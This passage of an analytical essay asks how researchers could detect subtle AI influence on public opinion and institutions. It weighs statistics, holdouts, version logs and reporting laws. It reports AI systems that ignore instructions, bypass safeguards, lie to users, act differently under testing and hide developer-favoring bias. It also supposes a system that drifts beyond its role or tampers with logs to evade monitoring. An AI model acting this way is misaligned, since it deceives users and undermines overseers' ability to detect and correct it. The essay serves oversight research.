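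The results for the maximum lag are especially concerning for gradual influence. Stein and colleagues suggest allowing for longer delays than seem necessary, because errors rose sharply when the maximum lag was too short. But a short record makes this impossible. With five monthly series and delays of up to a year, a Granger-style regression must estimate 5 × 12 = 60 coefficients for each outcome, more than the number of months since ChatGPT came out.

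## Would these methods catch a capable system whose influence is subtle?

No study has tested these methods on an AI system that was covertly trying to influence society. The nearest real case is a discontinued field experiment in which researchers had AI agents join debates in an online forum without telling the other members. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines how the agents presented themselves and argued, so it can't show whether an outsider could have detected their effect from ordinary records.

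Whether these methods would detect subtle influence therefore has to be judged from their assumptions, and which assumptions hold depends on the source of the influence. A chatbot can have a slant that nobody intended, people and institutions can gradually hand decisions to AI systems, or a system can pursue its own goals and hide that it is doing so.

### A slant that nobody intended

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models from five families edit people's posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. The edits still shifted the opinions expressed. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts about feminism more favorable and posts about atheism less favorable. Models from different developers had largely similar biases, perhaps because they learned from much of the same internet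 text.

Small biases can add up when people read each other's edited posts. In a simple version of the model that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and everyone starts with the same one:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × edited posts

edited post = m × writer's opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here λ is people's stubbornness, and ν is the opinion toward which the AI system pulls every post. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, λ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.7. The first edits move posts from 0.50 to 0.52, but opinion eventually settles at about 0.557, almost three times as far from 0.5. Seven rounds of posting produce 90 percent of that shift, so the records would show a gradual change rather than a jump.

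Some of the methods' assumptions are reasonable here. Nothing adjusts the slant to keep it out of the records, so an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and the slant may change on the dates of model updates, which gives researchers specific dates to examine. The main problem is the lack of a comparison group. If rival chatbots share the slant, comparing their users won't show the slant's effect, and a ban on one chatbot may only send people to another with a similar slant.

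The slant may also differ between users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) sent several AI systems the same questions from scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. The political bias of the answers depended on the user and changed between versions of a system. Opposite shifts in the opinions of left-wing and right-wing users could cancel out in the average, so an analyst would also have to measure how far apart people's opinions were.

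Other biases are specific to one developer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop, on behalf of a user considering investing in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than when it was OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose this influence. OpenAI's models showed no bias toward their own developer. Such biases were often small, and Betley and colleagues could measure them only by comparing many answers to prompts that differed in one detail, which someone reading a single conversation cannot do.

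Asking users is not a reliable substitute. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), fewer than one in four participants noticed any bias when a chatbot tried to steer them toward sponsored products.

Even a clearly measured change in opinion does not prove that a slant caused it. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), about 44 percent of participants said talking to a language model had changed their views on policy. Across 65 questions, the changes resembled those in deliberative polls, in which people discuss the issues with each other before answering. A chatbot could therefore shift opinion partly by informing people, and a method that estimates only the size of the shift cannot distinguish the effect of information from the effect of bias.

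### Searching a thousand outcomes for ten effects

An observer who doesn't know what a system influences might test everything on record. Suppose that there are 1,000 outcomes, that the system affects ten of them, and that each test has 30 percent power and a 5 percent false positive rate. The tests will flag

10 × 0.30 = 3 real effects

990 × 0.05 ≈ 50 false ones

Only about one flagged outcome in 18 is real, and seven of the ten real effects are missing from the list.

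A stricter threshold would prevent nearly all the false alarms, but it would also miss nearly all the real effects. To keep the chance of any false alarms below 5 percent, the analyst could require each result to be significant at the 0.005 percent level. The power of each test would then fall from 30 percent to about 0.4 percent, and the chance of finding at least one of the ten real effects would be about 4 percent.

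Testing the 53 flagged outcomes again on new data works better. If we keep only those whose second estimate is significant in the same direction as the first, about one real effect and one false one will remain. That list is manageable, but it omits nine of the ten real effects. Getting new data on a whole society may also require waiting several years or finding another country with a similar history.

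### Pooling weak signals

Testing outcomes one at a time wastes information if the influence has a consistent direction. Suppose that a chatbot shifts 100 opinions toward the same political side, each by half a standard error. A test of any one opinion would detect the shift only about 8 percent of the time. But the analyst can divide each estimate by its standard error, which gives a z value, and combine the results:

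combined z = (sum of the 100 z values) / √100

The expected sum is 100 × 0.5 = 50, so the combined z is 50/10 = 5, far above the usual threshold of 1.96.

This calculation assumes the errors in the 100 estimates are independent. In social records they often aren't, because one recession or scandal can move many opinions at once. If the correlation between every pair of errors is 0.1, the variance of the sum rises from 100 to 100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1 = 1,090. The combined z falls to 50/√1,090, or about 1.5, which is no longer significant. Adding more outcomes of the same kind would hardly help, since the combined z could never exceed 0.5/√0.1, or about 1.6.

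The analyst must also decide which direction counts as positive for each outcome before seeing the results. Chance errors average 0.8 standard errors in size, so someone who counted every shift as positive would get a combined z of about 8 from noise alone. Adding up the squares of the z values is valid and avoids choosing a direction, but it loses most of the signal. With independent errors, the sum would be about 125 instead of the 100 expected by chance, a difference of only 1.8 standard deviations. Guessing only 75 of the 100 directions correctly reduces the combined z from 5 to 2.5, and guessing 50 correctly reduces it to zero.

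Yakura and colleagues could specify the direction of change to look for in their podcast study because they had measured ChatGPT's word preferences in separate texts. The yearly speedup was 7 percent for the 36 words ChatGPT favors most, about 3 percent for the top tenth of words, and about 1 percent for all 3,535, so a search that treated every word alike would have found little. The signal was also unusually clear because a single model with a distinctive vocabulary, GPT-3.5, dominated the market for about 18 months.

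Audits of chatbots can also suggest which way opinions might shift, but they have to test what a system does in ordinary use. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked models directly about atheism, the models expressed positive opinions of it, but they tended to edit people's posts against it. An analyst who relied on the direct answers would have looked for a shift in the wrong direction.

### Handing decisions over gradually

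In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems replace that work, the dependence weakens, and people lose influence even if every AI system does what its operator asks and none seeks power. Competition is enough to drive the process, because firms and states that keep humans in charge may fall behind those that don't.

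They propose several measures of how far this has gone:

| Area | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | The share of popular content that people mainly create, and how common and deep relationships with AI are |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation, AI's role in law, policymaking and security, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes |

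Most of these methods would show how much people have handed over to AI systems, but not what difference that has made. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many social systems lack an external reference point for how well they serve people. Legislation, for example, can become more complex for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Labor's share of American GDP has a better baseline, since it has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, but researchers would still have to work out what caused a fall.

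Nobody has to conceal anything in this scenario, so analysts can take the records more or less at face value, but most of the other things the methods need are missing. The transfer has no start date, and it may take decades. Firms that hold back are a poor comparison group, because they lose business to those that don't. Changes in the economy also affect politics and culture, so an analyst can't use one of the three as a comparison for another. The usual outcome measures might even improve. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which GDP grows rapidly while people have less and less say over what the economy produces.

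Detailed records can show a trend without revealing its cause. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might be adopting false beliefs or leaving moral judgments and personal decisions to the chatbot. Even the most common severe problem, the potential to distort the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025.

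Sharma and colleagues write that the data do not support attributing the rise to any model version, although Anthropic had released two new models at about that time, which would seem to suit an interrupted time series. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. If researchers with access to the conversations can't tell what caused the rise, an outsider with yearly surveys has much less chance. Complaints would also be a poor warning, because users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual.

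Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to weaken the means people would use to reverse it, so early detection matters. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, worry about the same problem in armed forces, where small losses of control might go unnoticed until people have ceded authority. They suggest methods similar to forecasting or long-term studies might give earlier warning, once researchers define the problem more precisely.

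*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that scenarios in which this process continues unchecked are unrealistically simple if they ignore how society shapes technological progress. On that view, today's trends are a poor guide to where the transfer will end, so an early warning based on extending them could be a false alarm.

### A system that pursues its own ends

Analysts rarely need to state their assumption that an influence is unrelated to what they measure, but deliberate influence undermines that assumption. If a survey covers 20 opinions and an unintended slant shows up in none of them, the slant is probably small for similar opinions that the survey left out. The same null result is much weaker evidence if a system is choosing what to influence. The effect may also change over time, and a system that responds to people can cancel the correlations that would otherwise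 reveal its influence.

Audits are a less reliable guide to the direction of a capable system's influence because models may behave differently when they detect a test, as Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) note in *Scheming in the wild*. An observer can still reason about what a system with its own aims would probably want. Betley and colleagues, for example, mention the risk that models with pro-AI values could influence human attitudes in ways that reduce safety. A researcher could therefore list 30 opinions about AI regulation and oversight, write down the direction of concern for each, and test only those. This would produce one or two false alarms instead of 50, but it would miss a system with other aims.

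Natural experiments are still somewhat useful because access to the system can be interrupted for reasons unrelated to its aims, such as an engineer's mistake or a regulator's privacy complaint. The parallel trends assumption is then as plausible as it would be for any other system. However, an interruption would not reveal earlier influence that persists without access.

### Searching public records for loss of control

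Another approach is to look for the system's behavior instead of its effects. Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations and command-line sessions that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified 698 incidents related to scheming, their term for the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a system's developers or users. None was catastrophic, but in some, AI systems had ignored direct instructions, bypassed safeguards or lied to users.

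Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Growing use of AI agents might explain much of the rest. The method also depends on a user noticing something odd and posting about it, so it is better suited to detecting a deleted file than a slight change in many people's opinions.

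In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) draw on a literature review and 14 expert interviews to propose a broader effort to detect loss of control from public sources. In one of their scenarios, an institution deliberately gives an AI system wide access, and the system drifts beyond its intended role. For example, a defense ministry's logistics system gradually reroutes supplies and changes purchasing while giving explanations that satisfy its overseers. Outsiders could look for purchases concentrating on fewer suppliers, budgets diverging from stated strategy, or contract changes that keep expanding the system's scope. Bollinger and colleagues rate such records as highly feasible to monitor but of only medium value as evidence.

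They list three questions that only someone inside the institution can answer:

- Do the system's recommendations diverge from what commanders intend?
- Has the range of decisions it makes grown beyond the original limits?
- Do its justifications survive real scrutiny?

They therefore call open sources "complementary, not primary", and say that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. As of June 2026, they knew of no confirmed incident on which to test their framework.

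The proposal would be stronger if combined with causal methods. A new minister or a merger can also concentrate purchases on fewer suppliers, so an unusual pattern alone is not evidence of AI influence. Many procurement records go back decades, which gives analysts a long baseline, and ministries that did not adopt the system could provide a comparison. But a single ministry is only one treated unit, so even a sizable change could be hard to distinguish from chance.

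Bollinger and colleagues also point out that people can lose control of a useful system without any deception, because they review its output less and less critically. In that case the evidence is in how staff behave, which purchasing records barely capture.

### Do large effects always leave traces?

The optimistic argument is that a system can't change an election or a labor market without affecting many people, which will leave traces in many records. Bollinger and colleagues hypothesize that some traces in complex social systems can't be completely suppressed. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) offers limited support. In its simulated debates, AI personas were so consistent across topics that their consistency could help observers identify them. The study covered only short English replies in a single debate format.

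The pessimistic argument is that traces are useful only if they stand out. Suppose that an AI system shifts a national opinion by half a point a year, and that the opinion also drifts at random by about 2 points a year. After n years, the system has moved it by 0.5n points and the drift is typically 2√n points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the influence, an analyst needs the first number to be 2.8 times the second:

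0.5n = 2.8 × 2√n, so n ≈ 125 years

If the system shifts 100 opinions this way and the analyst knows the direction of each shift, pooling them reduces the wait to about 15 months when the opinions drift independently, or about 14 years when their drifts have a correlation of 0.1. All three figures assume that nothing else pushes opinion steadily in the same direction, which is hard to establish when everyone is exposed to the system.

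The optimists are therefore probably right that these methods would catch a broad shift in one direction, if someone has thought to look for it. Their case is weaker where a few people make the important decisions. An AI adviser that influenced a dozen ministers or central bankers could have a large effect on society without first changing public opinion. The consequences would eventually appear in the records, but as the effects of a law or an interest rate, and the records would not show how much the adviser had influenced the decision.

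## Which records and release practices would make influence measurable?

Many of the difficulties described so far come from how developers release AI systems and keep records. A developer that changed these practices would make its system's influence much easier to measure.

### How large would a holdout have to be?

The most useful step is to withhold a system or feature from a randomly chosen group, called a holdout, so that researchers can measure its effect.

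Suppose that opinion on some policy is evenly divided, which gives yes-or-no answers a standard deviation of 50 points, and that researchers want to detect a half-point change among people with access. If researchers also measure opinion in a much larger exposed group, almost all the chance error comes from the n people in the holdout, so

0.5 = 2.8 × 50/√n

This gives n = 280², or about 78,000 people. The number depends on what else the researchers know and want to know:

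| Situation | People in the holdout whose opinion is measured |
|---|---|
| One outcome | 78,000 |
| One outcome, and people's earlier answers predict half of the variance | 39,000 |
| Five outcomes named in advance | 117,000 |
| 1,000 outcomes | 240,000 |
| One outcome, but 40 percent of the holdout uses a rival chatbot with the same influence | 218,000 |

If only one person in 20 answers the survey, the basic case requires a holdout of about 1.6 million people. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) puts the number of ChatGPT search users in the European Union at 159.1 million, so the holdout would be about 1 percent of them.

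Testing 1,000 outcomes takes only about three times as many people as testing one, because the required sample grows slowly as the significance threshold gets stricter. But few people would answer 1,000 questions, so researchers would have to rely on outcomes already on record. Naming a few outcomes in advance is more practical, and it prevents the developer from publishing only the results it likes.

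### Why companies rarely run long holdouts

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, but a typical one lasts only between three days and three months.

The direction of a short-term result is usually right. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months 95 percent of the time. In one exception, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the rules that demote low-quality content such as clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

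Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. When researchers compared observational methods with a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, the observational estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

They were mainly interested in business outcomes and the effects of single changes. Companies often keep updating the version that the treated group uses, so a long holdout measures the combined effect of many changes. This is inconvenient for a company that wants to evaluate one feature, but anyone studying a system's influence on society may want to measure this combined effect.

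### Withholding a system from whole regions

Withholding the system from some individuals and comparing them with users misses any influence that users pass on to those individuals. Withholding it from whole regions, chosen at random, captures the influence that spreads within each region but greatly reduces statistical power.

Suppose that average opinion varies between regions with a standard deviation of 2 points for other reasons, and that half of the regions have to wait for the system. To detect a half-point change in the average, the study needs n regions in each group, where

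0.5 = 2.8 × 2 × √(2/n)

The study would need about 250 regions in each group, or 500 in all. If only a tenth of the regions wait for the system, the total rises to about 1,400. Few countries have that many regions separate enough to keep influence from spreading between them. If only 30 percent of people used the system and nobody else's opinion changed, detecting a half-point shift among users would take about eleven times as many regions. If users also influenced other people in their region, the regional effect would be larger and easier to detect.

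A developer could also combine the two designs by giving access to 10 percent of people in some regions and 90 percent in others, again at random. Comparing people without access in the two kinds of region would show how much the system influences them through its users. None of these designs can detect influence that reaches every region equally.

A developer that won't withhold a system for long can release it region by region in random order. Change.org itself chose which countries got its petition-writing tool first, and the main comparison depended on Australia. If the order had been random and included many countries, an event like Australia's referendum would have added to the chance error, which the margin of error accounts for.

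### Random release dates and version logs

Even if everyone has to get an update at once, the developer can choose the date at random. Suppose it draws one of eight possible weeks and names in advance an outcome and the direction it might move. If the update has no effect, the largest move in that direction has a one in eight chance of falling in the release week. The chance of this happening for three updates in a row, if none had an effect, is 1/8³, or 1 in 512. This design can detect an effect on the whole society, including influence that users and non-users share, but only if the effect appears quickly.

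Researchers would need a log of every version of the system, recording the date of each change, what changed, and the share of users who had each version each day. The log should include changes to a chatbot's standing instructions, which can alter its answers even when the model stays the same.

Current law requires much less. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified one. The report must give the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not how quickly users switched to the model or how its answers changed. Large developers also set their own criteria for when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

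Logs could also help when an AI system advises a few powerful people, who are too few for an adequate holdout group. A ministry could have officials record a provisional decision before they read the AI system's advice. The record would then show how often they changed their minds, and in which direction.

### Users who do different things with the same version

Researchers can also use differences that already exist. A new model may improve more at some tasks than at others, so people who use the same version for different work experience different quality. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, a paper from Google, calculates

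experienced quality = sum over tasks of (share of the user's activity × the version's quality at that task)

The shares come from an earlier period, because people may switch to whichever tasks the new version does well. The method compares users of the same version, so anything that affects all of them equally, such as publicity about the release, cancels out.

Tribbia tested this on 100,000 simulated users, with effects of known size added to the data. The method recovered 81 to 88 percent of the effect on how many days people used the system. A correction for errors in measuring the shares raised this to 102 percent. However, the same correction made a nearly perfect estimate for session length 15 percent too high.

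Real users would be a harder test than the simulation, in which quality rose from 3.50 to 4.41 for coding and from 2.79 to 3.77 for creative writing. For someone who spent 80 percent of the time coding and the rest writing, average quality was 0.43 points higher than for someone with the opposite mix before the updates, and 0.38 points higher after them. Since this gap hardly changed, an analyst using the method could easily mistake a lasting difference between programmers and writers for an effect of quality. Tribbia adjusts for users' subscriptions and earlier activity, but acknowledges that programmers' use might be growing faster for reasons unrelated to quality.

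If a chatbot's slant varied by subject, researchers could apply the same idea to influence by comparing people who mostly ask about taxes with people who mostly ask about recipes. But the comparison would miss any influence that all users share.

### Chance differences between replies

Suppose a chatbot gets equal numbers of questions about homework and relationships, and gives factual replies to 90 percent of the homework questions and 10 percent of the relationship questions. Users continue the conversation after 60 percent of homework questions and 40 percent of relationship questions, whichever type of reply they get. The records would then show users continuing after 58 percent of factual replies and 42 percent of other replies, even though the type of reply makes no difference. Athey and colleagues propose also logging a reply that the user could have received but did not, which would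 remove this kind of confounding.

A simple comparison would show that 58 percent of users continue after a factual reply and 42 percent after any other kind, a false effect of 16 points. The chatbot could instead draft two replies to each question and show one at random. For 18 percent of questions of each type, one draft would be factual and the other would not. Chance alone would decide which of the two the user sees, so the factual replies shown for these questions would be split evenly between the two types. Among these questions, 50 percent of users would then continue after either kind of reply, and the false effect would disappear.

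The analyst does not need to know what the questions were about. According to Athey and colleagues, some providers' systems can already output the probability of a reply, and where they can't, developers can estimate this by generating a few more replies to the same question. Developers could do this later, for a sample of conversations, to limit the cost.

The method can only measure the effect of something that varies between replies. If every reply has the same slant, no pair differs, so the slant's effect can't be measured. The method also suits immediate reactions better than slow changes in belief. If 1,000 slanted replies together shift opinion by 1 point, and each contributes equally, a single reply shifts it by 0.001 points. Detecting that shift would take about 39 billion exchanges in each group.

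### Adoption dates in public code

Outsiders can sometimes see who uses an AI system without its developer's help. When programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, their public code updates can carry a line naming Claude as a co-author. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, used the date of each programmer's first such line as the adoption date. They followed 5,346 programmers on GitHub for 28 months and compared those who had adopted Claude Code with those who had not yet adopted it.

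In the month of adoption, programmers used 2.5 more programming languages than expected, compared with an average of 0.9 before. The increase shrank to 1.2 the next month and 0.7 the month after. The first-month increase was still 1.7 without the updates that named Claude, so it was not just a count of Claude's own work.

But Quispe and Xu do not call this a causal effect. A programmer may install Claude Code because they have decided to start a project in an unfamiliar language, and the project would then explain both the adoption and the new language. The large jump in the first month and a rise in activity the month before both fit this explanation.

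They write that researchers would need something outside the programmer's control that changed who adopted Claude Code in order to make a causal claim. Their examples are a free version released region by region, a price change, and a cutoff that determines which institutions qualify for a subscription. Anthropic could provide the first by releasing a free version to regions in random order.

### Negative controls

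A negative control is an outcome that the AI system could not have affected but that a suspected confounder could. If the analysis finds an apparent effect on that outcome, something other than the system is probably responsible. Yakura and colleagues used a similar idea when they compared words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do with words that it uses about as often.

Negative controls are better at exposing confounding than at correcting for it. Suppose chatbot users' support for a policy rises by 3 points relative to non-users, and tests show the chatbot leans toward that policy. On a control question, where the chatbot has no lean and should have no influence, users' support rises by 2 points relative to non-users. Those 2 points must come from confounding or chance. If a confounder affects both questions equally, the chatbot's effect on support for the policy is 3 − 2 = 1 point.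 But if the confounder affects the control question only half as strongly as the policy question, it accounts for 4 points on the policy question, and the chatbot lowered support by 1 point.

A control that shows no effect is evidence against a confounder only if that confounder would have affected the result. Quispe and Xu pretended that each programmer had adopted Claude Code a year earlier and found an increase of just 0.003 languages. This is good evidence that adopters were not already on a different trend, but it can't rule out the new-project explanation, because programmers had no particular reason to start a project on the false date.

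Future exposure can also serve as a control, since next month's model can't affect what people do today. Tribbia tried this, but the next version's quality was so closely correlated with the current version's (0.97) that the test found an effect and couldn't show whether anything was wrong with the analysis.

Suitable controls are hard to find for a general-purpose chatbot, which might influence almost any opinion. Opinions expressed before its release always qualify, and are useful even in a randomized experiment. If people in a holdout get frustrated, leave for a rival and ignore the survey, those who still answer may no longer resemble the exposed group. Comparing the two groups' earlier opinions could reveal this difference.

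### What researchers and regulators can see

Article 40(4) of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request company data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or mental health. Article 40(12) gives a wider group, including researchers at nonprofits, a right to data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. AlgorithmWatch is using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites.

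ChatGPT came under these rules on August 31, 2026, when the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. It has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. As of early December, researchers therefore cannot yet rely on them.

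It is also unclear whether the rules cover ordinary conversations. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) gives the example of a local election, where a request for a list of candidates should be covered but a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If that argument fails, researchers could miss the conversations most likely to influence opinion. Even full access to OpenAI's records would not give them a comparison group.

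American state laws address disasters rather than gradual influence. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A slow change in public opinion caused by a model would not meet these definitions. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although the office must produce an anonymized summary every year from 2027.

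New York's RAISE Act, which uses similar definitions, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and that the public will not have access to the reports. Registration for large developers opened on November 10, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced a dedicated enforcement team a week later. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing confidential reports between states through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would help regulators but not independent researchers.

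### Continuous public indicators

Public indicators provide a baseline before the next AI system is released. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) combines the monthly ADP employment figures with surveys of AI adoption and a tracker of 12 signs that AI is transforming the American economy. As of May 2026, it showed strong evidence of transformation for two of these signs, mild evidence for three and none for seven.

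These ratings do not measure AI's effect. One of the two "strong" indicators is the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, which was already rising long before chatbots. The employment figures are timely, but their fixed set of 25,000 firms has the same gaps as the ADP sample in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. The adoption surveys are separate from the payroll records, so they don't link firms' AI use to their hiring, as Frank and colleagues call for.

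An equivalent for opinion would be a monthly survey that puts the same questions to the same people and records which chatbots they use and how often. It would be most valuable if it began before a major release, because nobody can collect pre-release answers afterwards.

### Objections to measuring influence this way

A holdout does not require researchers to read conversations, which would raise serious privacy concerns. They only need to know which group each person was in and how that person answered a survey, and they can publish averages over tens of thousands of people. Logging alternative replies is more intrusive, although the developer could label the replies itself and share only the labels.

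Withholding a useful tool deprives people of its benefits, as Sigerson and colleagues stress, and companies also have to maintain an old version for the holdout. Tribbia writes that many are unwilling to do this. If companies release the tool in a random order, people only have to wait for it, and some companies have to stagger their releases anyway. A holdout can also get the previous version instead of nothing. The objection to withholding is strongest for safety improvements, since it would be hard to justify keeping a million people on a version known to encourage self-harm to measure the benefit of fixing it.

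Developers may also argue that detailed version logs would help competitors. SB 53 offers a possible compromise. It lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A similar rule for version logs would preserve the evidence for later investigation. Developers could also publish the date and reach of each change immediately and the technical details later.

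Most of these designs depend on the developer's own records, which is the hardest objection to them. A company could leave out an inconvenient change or alter the comparison, as Meta did when it adjusted Facebook's ordinary feed during the 2020 election experiment. To limit this, the developer could deposit an encrypted list of who is in the holdout with an outside body before the release, and an independent polling organization could measure the outcomes.

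A capable system trying to hide its influence might also tamper with the logs, or behave differently toward people it expected researchers to survey. Researchers could make such selective behavior harder by choosing whom to survey only after the conversations ended. The system would then have to avoid influencing almost anyone to be confident of escaping detection.
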